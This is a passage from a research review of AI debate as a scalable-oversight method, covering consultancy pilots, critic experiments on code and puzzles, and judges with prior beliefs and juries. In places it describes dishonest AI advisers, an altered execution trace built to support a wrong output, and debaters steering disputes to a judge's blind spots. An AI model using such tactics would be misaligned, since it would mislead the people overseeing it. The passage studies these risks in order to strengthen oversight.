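| Average searches | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

Judges were more accurate with consultancy than with debate in both pilots, but the samples are tiny. Over the two pilots, judges made four mistakes in 20 debates and one in 20 consultancies. By an exact test, the chance of a difference at least this large would be about one in three if the methods were equally good. Both mistakes in the first pilot's debates concerned the same function.

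The researchers had planned to use consultancy as both a baseline and a check on the experiment. They wanted to study AI systems that can exploit a person's ignorance, so a dishonest consultant should often have fooled the judge, but it rarely did. In one question, a function counted the sentences in a text that begin with the word "I", and the input was "Hello world". A consultant assigned to defend the wrong answer, 1, appealed to a "unique, conceptual logic embedded within the function". The judge could see that this was evasive without knowing any Python. Another judge reported solving a function step by step without help, so the gap in expertise was sometimes smaller than intended.

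Claude 3 Opus refused to take part if the prompt suggested misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched sides and argued for the right answer. The team removed those instructions and moved to harder functions. They also gave the dishonest model a step-by-step record of the program running, which another copy of Claude had altered to support the wrong output. The refusals became less common, but honest debaters also made more mistakes, and one consultant argued that 14 is less than 5.

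The second pilot was also a weak test of dishonesty because only two of its ten consultants were dishonest. That is the only split that fits the judges' average confidence in the right answer, which was 65.6% with honest consultants, 87.5% with dishonest ones, and 70% overall. A judge who believed every consultant would have scored 80%.

The postmortem's author writes, "I don't see this as a negative result for debate", and takes the high consultancy scores to mean that the setting was not valid. This is reasonable, since the team had decided in advance what a valid setting required. Debate could also have failed the test. If consultants had fooled the judges and debaters had fooled them just as often, the result would have counted against debate. The pilots do show how hard it was in 2024 to find a model able and willing to deceive people about code. The author suggests deliberately training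 models to mislead, which would be harder for academic groups than for AI companies.

A dishonest debater could, in principle, invent rules for Python that are consistent with one another and that a beginner can't refute. The judge would then need an outside source, but these judges searched little and badly, sometimes typing in only the name of a variable. A commenter on the postmortem suggested that the judges could have asked both models what to search for.

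### How the baseline changes the conclusion

The same debate results can look like a success, a null result or a failure, depending on what debate is compared with. Suppose a judge who can see everything scores 76% after a debate, 62% after assigned consultancy, 75% alone and 80% after open consultancy. These figures are invented, but they follow the pattern that Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found with their weaker judges. One researcher could accurately report a 14-point gain over assigned consultancy, another almost no effect compared with the judge alone, and a third a 4-point loss compared with open consultancy.

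The 14-point gain is the most misleading, because the judge would have done nearly as well with no help. Assigned consultancy lowered the judge's score by 13 points, because the adviser was dishonest half the time, and debate only made up for that loss. Similarly, on the image questions, the judge did significantly worse with consultancy than alone, and not significantly better with debate. A gain over assigned consultancy therefore doesn't show that the judge needed an adviser.

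The real debates run by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues show the same thing. Open debate reuses the assigned debates, so the judge's accuracy is the same in both apart from invalid replies. Letting the model pick its side changes only the consultancy results, and that change is enough for debate to lose its lead and either tie with consultancy or fall behind it.

The New York pilots had no condition in which judges answered on their own. If non-programmers would have guessed without debate, it raised their accuracy from about 50% to 80%, but if they could have solved most of the easier functions by reading them patiently, debate may have added nothing. The comparison with consultancy, at 95% over both pilots, doesn't show which is true.

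The 2024 evidence that debate improves on asking the judge directly, the comparison that matters most to a developer, is weak. Google DeepMind's later review, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), says that without a hidden text, debate does not significantly outperform asking the weak judge directly. This slightly overstates the original results, which included a small gain for GPT-3.5, but it describes the overall pattern fairly. Those results come from 2024 models that were prompted to debate but never trained for it. With newer models, Elasky and colleagues found in 2026 that debate beat open consultancy in three of five pairings in which the judge could see everything.

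## A critic checking a proposed answer in code and logic

If a critic finds one real mistake in a program, the judge may not need to check every line. In 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested whether this helps weak judges. One model wrote a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, a copy of that model looked for mistakes, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Judges became much better at telling right solutions from wrong ones with three of the five pairs of models, but did not improve with the other two. The researchers also proposed a condition that distinguishes the pairs where judges improved from those where they didn't, which a developer could check before running any debates.

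### How the format works

1. The proposer writes a solution.
2. The critic reads it, decides whether it agrees, and gives its reasons.
3. Proposer and critic argue for two more rounds. They speak simultaneously, and neither may change position.
4. The judge, which sees the problem and the whole exchange, rules the solution right or wrong.

The main comparison is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution for two rounds without a critic. In two shorter conditions, the judge sees either the solution alone or the solution and the critic's opening.

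When an experimenter assigns the sides, models often argue badly for the false one. Carro and colleagues, who used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters, made each one stick to a fixed line of reasoning because the two might otherwise have drifted towards the same position. A critic that is free to agree never has to argue against an answer it judges correct. The judge assesses a single answer that may well be wrong, instead of choosing between two answers knowing that one is right.

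### Results for five pairs of models

The programming problems are 976 tasks from CodeContests+, a collection of competition problems with hidden tests that a correct program must pass. The puzzles are the 120 evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2. Each shows a few grids of coloured cells before and after an unstated transformation, and the solver has to apply the same transformation to a new grid. An answer is correct only if every cell matches.

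The table shows the share of tasks each model solves alone and how much the judge improves when debate replaces open consultancy. One point of macro-F1 is 0.01.

| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Change in macro-F1, in points (95% interval) | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | +7.6 |
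| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | +10.8 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | +10.9 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | +1.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | +0.6 |

The two null results are fairly informative, since the experiment would probably have detected a gain of three to five points.

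The accuracy figures come from the LessWrong discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a post about the same experiments. Julian Michael objected there that macro-F1 might favour debate even if the judges were guessing, because a guesser who accepts half of all answers scores higher than one who accepts nearly all of them. The researchers replied that, for the larger Qwen pair, a guesser that accepted answers as often as the real judge did would score 0.498 after debate and 0.487 after consultancy, which accounts for about one point of the 14-point difference.

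A more serious problem is that the judge's prompt told it to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example itself, which led the Qwen3.5-35B judge to invent bugs. In one case, proposer and critic both correctly accepted a program, but the judge rejected it because a negative index would corrupt a list, although the line above ruled that out. With a simpler prompt, the judge did much better after consultancy and about the same after debate, so debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the more reliable estimate for this pair. They did not repeat the test on the puzzles, so those gains might also shrink with a simpler prompt.

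Extra computation does not seem to explain the result on code. Adding a second, independent consultant raised macro-F1 by 2.1 points for the larger Qwen pair, which was not significant, and lowered it by 5.6 points for the smaller pair.

The researchers later added mathematics problems and reported that debate beat consultancy for two of three pairs. Only one of those two gains survives a comparison with showing the judge the bare answer:

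| Mathematics, judge's macro-F1 | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

All three judges became less accurate when they heard the proposer defend its answer. With gpt-oss, debate only reversed that loss. On code and puzzles, the three large gains from debate remain when the comparison is with a judge who sees only the answer, at 15 to 19 points under the original prompt. Mathematics is also an awkward test for a critic, because models often reach the right number through faulty steps. A critic that correctly objects to such a step is marked wrong because the final answer matches the answer key.

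### Fewer wrong answers accepted

In the three successful pairs, debate mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. The table shows each kind of error as a share of all verdicts.

| Pair | Wrong answers accepted, consultancy | Wrong answers accepted, debate | Right answers rejected, consultancy | Right answers rejected, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 16.0% | 8.7% | 3.5% | 3.4% |
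| Gemini | 18.3% | 8.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Opus | 27.7% | 18.5% | 2.5% | 0.8% |

The larger Qwen proposer was wrong on about 26% of the problems. Its judge therefore accepted roughly three in five wrong answers after consultancy and one in three after debate. For training, accepting fewer wrong answers is more valuable than rejecting fewer right ones, because rejecting a right answer withholds a reward, while accepting a wrong one teaches the model to repeat the mistake.

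The result is different for Opus 4.5 when the baseline is seeing only the answer. Opus can solve few of these puzzles, and with only the answer it rejected many right ones. Adding the critic's opening made it 33 points more likely to accept a right answer and 8.5 points more likely to accept a wrong one. A critic evidently counters a judge's bias in either direction, and most judges are biased towards accepting after a one-sided defence.

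### When a critic helps

A critic can be better at checking answers than at solving tasks and still not help. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, and the debater in all five pairs was better at checking. Models that solved 60% to 74% of tasks classified 76% to 91% of answers correctly, yet two of the pairs gained nothing.

Elasky and colleagues propose instead that debate helps when the critic has a "usable advantage", which requires two things:

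- The critic is better at classifying the proposer's answers than the judge is when it sees only the answer.
- The judge treats the critic's statements as claims to check, and does not just repeat them.

The table shows how well the critics meet the classification requirement. Each critic's score comes from the researchers' counts of the right and wrong answers it endorsed.

| Pair | Critic's macro-F1 | Judge's, answer only | Critic's lead | Judge's, with critic's opening |
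|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, code | 0.856 | 0.661 | +0.195 | 0.846 |
| Gemini, puzzles | 0.898 | 0.719 | +0.179 | 0.896 |
| Opus, puzzles | 0.741 | 0.621 | +0.120 | 0.761 |
| gpt-oss, code | 0.731 | 0.789 | −0.058 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 0.735 | 0.729 | +0.006 | 0.752 |

The critic had a large lead in the three pairs where debate helped and no lead in the other two. In every pair, the judge that read the critic's opening ended up within about four points of the critic.

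When the researchers had new judges read the larger Qwen pair's existing transcripts, the critic's contribution also shrank almost exactly in line with its lead over the judge. The simpler prompt raised the judge's answer-only score from 0.661 to 0.746, and replacing the judge with Qwen3.5-122B under the original prompt raised it to 0.801. The score with the critic's opening stayed at about 0.847 each time, so the critic's contribution fell from 18.5 points to 10.1 and 4.6.

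The evidence about checking comes from the transcripts. In one programming problem, the task is to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposer's program accepted any s from n up to a maximum, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge reran the sample inputs and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out that the lower bound was wrong, the judge could check a small sum instead of the whole long program. It worked out that three nodes give a total of at least 5, saw that the program would accept a total of 3, and rejected it.

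The gpt-oss judge missed a similar chance. A program gave the right output for every input except 0, and the critic pointed to that input. The judge replied with a table in which the program handled 0 as a special case. The program had no such case, but the judge accepted it with 99% confidence.

To measure how common this is, the researchers had Claude Opus label whether judges did any checking of their own in their correct verdicts. In the three successful pairs, judges did so in 91% to 100% of correct verdicts after debate. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% after consultancy but only 31% after debate, and the smallest Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% to 53%. No person has verified the labels, but the fall from 82% to 31% is probably too large to be due to labelling errors.

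Other figures make it doubtful that checking is what matters. In the later post, Elasky and colleagues report that the larger Qwen judge's recall, its rate of correct identification, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. They conclude that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping", although the same judge appeared to check nearly everything. A judge can evidently write out a check and still agree with the critic when the critic is wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which accounts for some of the drop in recall.

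The critic's lead alone predicts all five results, so the requirement about checking isn't needed to explain them, though it may still be true. In these five pairs, the judges that checked least were also the ones whose critics had no lead, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. It also can't rule out a simpler one, that debate starts to help once models are capable enough, because the three successful pairs were also the most capable. Carro and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues both cite the result as showing that debate helps only when the critic, or debater, classifies better than the judge. That fits the pattern, but five pairs are too few to establish it, as Elasky and colleagues themselves warn.

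### Rebuttals added nothing measurable

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening speech. In the three successful pairs, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches on 94% to 99% of tasks, and macro-F1 did not differ significantly. For the larger Qwen pair, the full debate used about 60,000 tokens (word fragments) per problem, compared with about 31,000 without the later speeches. With the smallest judge, the later speeches changed 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 from acceptance to rejection, but they did not make the judge more accurate overall.

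The format may be partly to blame, because the critic can't change its position. In one debate, the critic simulated a correct program but left out a step that updates a counter, so it predicted the wrong output. The proposer pointed to the missing step, but the critic repeated the faulty simulation. A critic allowed to concede might have given the judge new information.

These models had not been trained to use a reply, so the result applies only to prompted debaters. When the research group Arcadia Alignment selected proposers' answers by how well they did with the judge, adding a rebuttal round made the selected answers more accurate on code and puzzles but less accurate on formal proofs. Kenton and colleagues found that an extra round helped a weaker judge during training.

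### Is this still debate?

Michael also questioned whether the format tests debate at all. With a critic that may agree, he wrote, "it just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with an assistant. He wants scalable oversight research to test the adversarial case, in which someone is trying to mislead the judge.

The researchers accepted that their format is not adversarial. They chose it partly because it allows a fair comparison with open consultancy, where nobody has to defend an answer they reject either. They plan to train models on both this game and the zero-sum one, and they described a possible reward scheme. If the proposer and critic disagree, the winner gets a reward and the loser gets a penalty. If they agree, both get a penalty if the answer is wrong and nothing otherwise.

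Under this scheme the critic's honesty would still depend on the judge. Suppose every reward and penalty is one point and the judge decides which answers are wrong. Let p be the chance that the judge rejects an answer the critic attacks, and q the chance that it rejects one the critic endorses. Attacking earns 2p − 1 on average and endorsing earns −q, so attacking pays whenever

p > (1 − q) / 2.

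If q is 10%, a critic that can get correct answers rejected more than 45% of the time does best by attacking them. The game then becomes adversarial, regardless of any instructions in the prompt to collaborate.

Michael's objection is sound. In the successful pairs, the judge did about as well as the critic, so a developer could have used the critic's own opinion as the reward and dropped the judge. A judge is still worth keeping because a critic trained to win may stop giving its honest opinion. These critics had no incentive to be dishonest, so the experiment shows that a weak judge can use good advice, which debate needs, but it doesn't show that the judge can resist bad advice. The critics did sometimes give bad advice by accident. On code, they rejected correct answers in 3% to 11% of all debates, often after simulating the program incorrectly.

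### Using the condition as a forecast

Elasky and colleagues suggest auditing a small sample of tasks with known answers before using debate. The judge first classifies the proposer's answers with no argument, and the critic classifies the same answers. If C is the critic's macro-F1 and J the judge's, their results suggest a rough forecast:

gain from adding the critic's opening ≈ C − J.

If C is no higher than J, the developer can save the money. If C is higher, the next step is to run some short debates and read them to see whether the judge checks what the critic says.

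The test needs a large enough sample and a correct answer key. The measured gains were uncertain by eight to ten points either way with 120 puzzles, and by two to four with 976 programming problems. In an earlier study with weaker models, Elasky and Nakasako found debate worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. In the worst case, two models each proposed a program, and the judge endorsed 90% of the wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when it saw only the programs. The later paper attributes that increase to faulty tests and ambiguous task descriptions. An automated review flagged problems in 646 of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks, including one whose tests required three files with the same name in one folder.

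The forecast requires known answers, but developers want to use debate on tasks that have none. They would have to audit a similar task with an answer key and hope that the critic's lead carries over. They would also have to repeat the audit during training, because C and J both change when the proposer and critic do. The forecast does not apply directly to debates with assigned sides, where the debaters take no position of their own that could be scored.

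So far the formula only describes the results it was based on. To test it, researchers could publish C − J for new pairs of models before running any debates. The most informative pairs would meet only one of the two requirements, such as a critic with a large lead and a judge that rarely checks. If debate still helps such a pair, checking is unnecessary, at least with honest critics. Judges and critics from different developers would also be worth testing, because the judge and critic in each of the five pairs came from the same model family and may share blind spots. Researchers could also plant false objections to right answers, most of which a judge would dismiss if it checked them instead of repeating the critic.

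## Judges who begin with a belief about the answer

In most of the hidden-story experiments, the judge had never seen the story and so could have no opinion about the answer. People who supervise AI systems will often have opinions, which creates two problems. A judge who is right after a debate may have been right before it, so final accuracy doesn't measure the debate's effect. A debater who can guess what the judge already believes may also exploit it by defending a falsehood that fits that belief.

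Researchers can deal with the first problem by asking the judge twice. Let s be the share of judges who are right before the debate, k the share of those who keep their right answer, and c the share of the others who switch to it. Then

accuracy after the debate = s × k + (1 − s) × c.

The same debate can make one group of judges more accurate and another less accurate. If 90% of judges who start with the right answer keep it, and 40% of those who start with the wrong answer switch to the right one, a group that starts at 50% accuracy ends at 65%, while a group that starts at 95% falls to 87.5%.

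### Contested claims about COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) surveyed 650 people in the United States to find judges with strong opinions, and selected 68. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. The judges had to decide whether specific claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Experts had already checked the claims against journal articles.

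OpenAI's GPT-4o argued both sides in the debates and one assigned side in the consultancies. Each session had three rounds, and the judge could ask questions. GPT-4o could cite web pages that the researchers had collected, including misinformation that supported the false side. Judges gave a verdict and a confidence rating before and after each of 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy | Debate's final lead |
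|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% | 4.7 points |

The 15.2 and 4.7 points that Rahman and colleagues describe as improvements in accuracy are gaps between debate and consultancy. Debate itself raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. The gaps differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate. Neither the 4.7-point gap (p = 0.2) nor the difference between the two gaps (p = 0.13) is statistically significant.

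Mainstream judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy almost entirely because they kept more of their right answers. Judges who started out wrong switched to the right answer in 36 of 83 debates and 35 of 83 consultancies, nearly the same rate. But judges who started out right switched to the wrong answer in only 20 of 149 debates, compared with 52 of 144 consultancies. When a lone adviser argued against a mainstream judge's right answer, the judge kept that answer only 39.5% of the time. Sceptical judges kept theirs 60.9% of the time, perhaps because they trusted an AI adviser less, though the study did not test this.

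Debate also improved the judges' calibration. Their Brier score (lower is better) fell from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and rose from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. After a consultancy, judges would have done better by always answering 50%, which scores 0.25.

The study's design favoured debate. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then picked the 51 who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well to judge the debates. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. They started only slightly more accurate, but care may matter more once there are arguments to assess. The seven-point rise from before to after the debates is safer evidence than the ten-point lead because it compares the same judges at both points, though some of the rise might have come from judges simply thinking again.

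### Unfamiliar science

For their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments on which people were likely to have only weak opinions, including mirror-image molecules, exascale computers and supersonic aircraft. For each, they wrote a true and a false general statement, and ten pairs of specific statements that followed from them. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so constrained an existing market, and the false one is that the government funded exploratory research and then gave up. Someone who thinks that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably reject the true statement.

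Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507 after quality checks, spread over five conditions. Each participant first chose between the general statements and then between two specific ones. Participants in the main debate condition then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about the specific statements, and chose again. In the debate about supersonic flight, one side cited Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976, and the other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist.

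In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, and the rise remained significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.028). With an assigned consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Condition | Right before | Kept a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 38 of 92 | 34 of 38 | 19 of 54 | 53 of 92 |
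| Consultancy | 41 of 80 | 23 of 41 | 16 of 39 | 39 of 80 |

Comparing debate's 16-point gain with consultancy's 2.5-point loss exaggerates the difference between the methods, because the debate group started ten points lower. A larger share of its members held the wrong general belief, and at the start only 20% of those people were right on the specific question, compared with 37.5% of their counterparts in the consultancy group. Final accuracy was about nine points higher with debate. With so few people, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −6 to +24 points, so the final scores alone don't show that debate beat consultancy.

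The low starting point also casts doubt on the size of the gain. The other four groups all started between 50% and 52%, so the 41.3% was probably partly bad luck, and some of the rise may be a return to the average. Two of those groups also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with others. One rose from 52.0% to 63.0%, and the other from 50.5% to 54.3%. Together, the 324 people in all three groups went from 48.5% to 58.6%. Ten points is therefore a better estimate of the gain than 16, and a gain of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance.

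As in the COVID-19 study, debate's clearest advantage was that judges kept their right answers. People kept right answers much more often after debate (89%) than after consultancy (56%), though they corrected wrong answers slightly less often after debate (35%, compared with 41%). This advantage depends heavily on the baseline, and neither study compared debate with an adviser who could choose which side to defend.

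Consultancy also made judges more confident without making them more accurate. Average confidence rose from 57% to 73% after consultancy and from 58% to 68% after debate. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy after debate than after consultancy. In the main debate group and the group that later held discussions, judges who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges.

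Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit carries over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one on the same topic, such as whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered before the debate. After correction for multiple tests, the p-value for doing better than chance was 1.0, so this result is not evidence of transfer. The researchers note that it is almost the same as the 57.6% in the main debate group, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −15 to +13 points, which is also consistent with no transfer. Transfer is plausible, since learning about Concorde should help with both questions, but the experiment was too small to show it.

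The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no domain experts checked them. Some are debatable. For instance, the dataset lists as true the claim that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs, but whether this is true depends on what counts as an organ.

### Model judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* is named for the contrast between these people and the model judges, which read the same debates. The table shows the more capable models, with no belief added to their instructions. Each model read nearly every debate twice, with the arguments in reverse order the second time.

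| Judge | Right before | Kept a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer | Right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 166 of 168 | 13 of 30 | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 184 of 184 | 6 of 14 | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 169 of 180 | 10 of 16 | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 160 of 171 | 8 of 27 | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 145 of 162 | 5 of 28 | 78.9% | 0.068 |

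The models had much less to gain than the people because they already knew most of the answers. Of the 324 people who read a debate and answered the same question again, 84% of those who started right stayed right, and 35% of those who started wrong corrected themselves. At those rates, people who started at 85% accuracy would have ended at about 77%, lower than Claude Sonnet 4, though people who knew that much might have been harder to mislead. The title therefore partly reflects a difference in starting points. GPT-5.2 responded to the debates better than people did by both measures.

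Three small open models also became less accurate. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Position bias explains much of the decline. Llama 3.1 8B was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second.

Carro and colleagues wrote a general belief into each model judge's instructions, making it false in some cases so that the judge would start out wrong. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards the belief it was given. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved in both cases, from 97% to 100% and from 4% to 20%. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told the judge to answer from the assigned perspective and not to rely on its general knowledge, but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that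 kept a false belief may have been resistant to good arguments, or may only have been following its instructions.

Rahman and colleagues had found a much more favourable result when they gave GPT-4o the age, politics, education and COVID-19 opinions of their human participants. After debates, these persona judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. The researchers suggest such judges could help supervise advanced models.

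It is unclear why a persona would make a judge more accurate, especially since half the personas held sceptical views. The personas did not make the model decide more like the people it was imitating. After debates, it agreed with their verdicts 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without. The instructions may also have differed in other ways. In the published consultancy prompts, only the version with a persona defines verified evidence. GPT-4o also played both debaters, so the 78.5% is weak evidence of how accurate a judge would be if it were weaker than the models it supervises.

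### Debaters that know what the judge thinks

A debater that can choose its side may choose the one the judge already favours. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested this with moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. They asked four models each question five times, and again in different words. They kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. Before a debate, a model read a description of a judge likely to hold the opposite view to its own, then picked a side. The models tended to pick the judge's side over their own.

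In the debates, models were more persuasive to the judge, a neutral Claude 3.5 Haiku, when they defended what they believed. But when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, it rated the arguments against the model's belief higher, particularly for clarity and relevance. An argument can evidently look better on its own and still lose the debate, which is a reason to be careful about choosing speeches by their apparent quality. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether the judge was more accurate when debaters argued for what they believed.

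The models' choice of side is a problem in formats where debaters choose what to argue. If both debaters expect the judge to favour a popular mistake, they may both endorse it, leaving nobody to correct the judge. Assigning opposite sides avoids this, and the COVID-19 study's results with assigned sides are somewhat reassuring. Telling GPT-4o debaters about the judge's background and opinions did not make the persona judges less accurate (78.5%, compared with 77.3% when the debaters weren't told). But those debaters had not been trained to exploit this information.

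### Errors that debaters can steer towards

A judge's beliefs are one source of systematic error, which follows a pattern and doesn't average out. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. Systematic errors are particularly dangerous in debate because the debaters influence which small question the judge finally has to settle. Even if a judge is wrong about only one ordinary question in a hundred, a dishonest debater can win by steering the dispute to that question.

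UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) sets out the problem mathematically and proposes a partial remedy. Let H(x) be a person's answer to a question x, and let μ be a distribution of questions. The assumption is that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of them:

Pr[H(x) is wrong] ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ,

and that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Under the proposed rule, Bob may replace the human answers to some questions with any answers he likes, as long as those questions make up no more than a fraction ε of μ. If both play perfectly, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any set of human errors of that size. She can't rely on one convenient mistake by the judge, because Bob would overrule it.

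Choosing μ is difficult. If μ represents the questions people ordinarily answer, trained debaters may ask strange questions, almost all from the small fraction that people get wrong. Developers could instead have μ represent the questions that trained debaters actually ask, which they can observe, but they have no particular reason to assume that people are right about those questions.

A commenter also objected that if Bob chooses which answers to replace after he has seen the statement in dispute, he can use his whole allowance on the few answers Alice needs. Those may be the answers to a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so Alice would lose even when she is right. The rule is therefore useful only for claims with many independent lines of support. Another commenter asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the true answers. The reply was that teams of experts with more time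 could check a sample, or that developers could raise ε until debate stops being useful and then lower it a little. The second method doesn't show whether the resulting ε gives developers enough protection.

### Juries

Another possible defence is to use several judges. Carro and colleagues cite *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026), a theoretical paper that argues that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

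The usual case for juries comes from an eighteenth-century result, Condorcet's jury theorem. If three judges vote independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³.

If each judge independently has a probability p = 0.7 of being right, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three judges and 87% with seven. If p = 0.3, the vote is right only 22% of the time with three judges and 13% with seven, so voting lowers accuracy when judges lean toward the same wrong answer.

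A group with good average accuracy can still have this problem. Suppose each judge is right 90% of the time on three quarters of the questions and 10% of the time on the rest, where nearly everyone holds the same misconception. Average accuracy is 70%, but a jury of three reaches only about 74%, and no jury of such judges can exceed 75%, however large it is. A debater who steers the dispute to the misconception beats a single judge 90% of the time and a jury of three 97% of the time. A jury protects against this only if its members have different misconceptions.

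Carro and colleagues tested voting by sorting their human judges, after the experiment, into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 31 groups before the debate and 45 after it, a rise from 43.1% to 62.5% (p = 0.028). When the researchers weighted votes by confidence, the figures were 33 and 47. They report confidence weighting as the most accurate method for people, but it was right in only two more groups than a simple majority.

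Most of the 19-point rise comes from the debate, and voting added about four points. Individual judges were right 58.6% of the time after reading a debate. By Condorcet's formula, a majority vote of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time, which is almost exactly what the groups achieved. Groups in which most members had started with the wrong general belief improved from 19% to 42%, so their majority vote was still wrong more often than right.

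Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. In one condition, groups of two to four people read the debate and then talked for three to ten minutes, with one of the researchers as a neutral coordinator. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while average confidence rose from 66% to 71%.

Discussion sometimes made panels of model judges less accurate. Carro and colleagues built panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and gave a narrow majority either the true or the false general belief. When panels of three had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the drop occurred in panels whose majority had the true belief, where accuracy fell from 93% to 82%. Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three under any of the rules the researchers compared.

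Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels that mixed five different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels of identical judges fell slightly. This fits the case for diverse juries, but the members of the mixed panels had varied demographic personas too. The false beliefs had also influenced them less, since they were right 61% of the time before the debate, compared with 51% in the identical panels. The discussion may have helped because more members knew the answer to begin with.

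In the panels of identical judges, outvoted members who held the true belief gave up the right answer more often than outvoted members who held the false belief adopted it (26% compared with 18% in panels of three). Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive when the two sides are otherwise evenly matched, which would contradict the central claim of debate. But the difference is not statistically significant, and it comes from judges persuading one another, with no debater trying to expose the error.

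## Selecting the best arguments as a cheap substitute for training

Nobody had trained the debaters in these studies to exploit what a judge believes. Developers could try such training to see what it does, but training is expensive, and a failed run is hard to interpret because the fault may lie with the rules of the debate, the judge, or any of the training algorithm's many settings. Researchers therefore want tests that go further than prompting without changing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

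There are three kinds of training-free test:

- **Statistics at the starting point.** Experimenters run debates between untrained models and measure, for example, whether the proposer earns more reward when its answer is right. This shows only how training would begin.
- **Repeated sampling.** They sample many outputs and favour the ones that earn the most reward, which imitates some of the effect of training.
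- **Prompt or in-context optimisation.** They rewrite the debaters' instructions, or show the debaters how earlier debates turned out, so that they win more often. A model that reasons about its past defeats may not discover the same tactics as one whose weights have changed.

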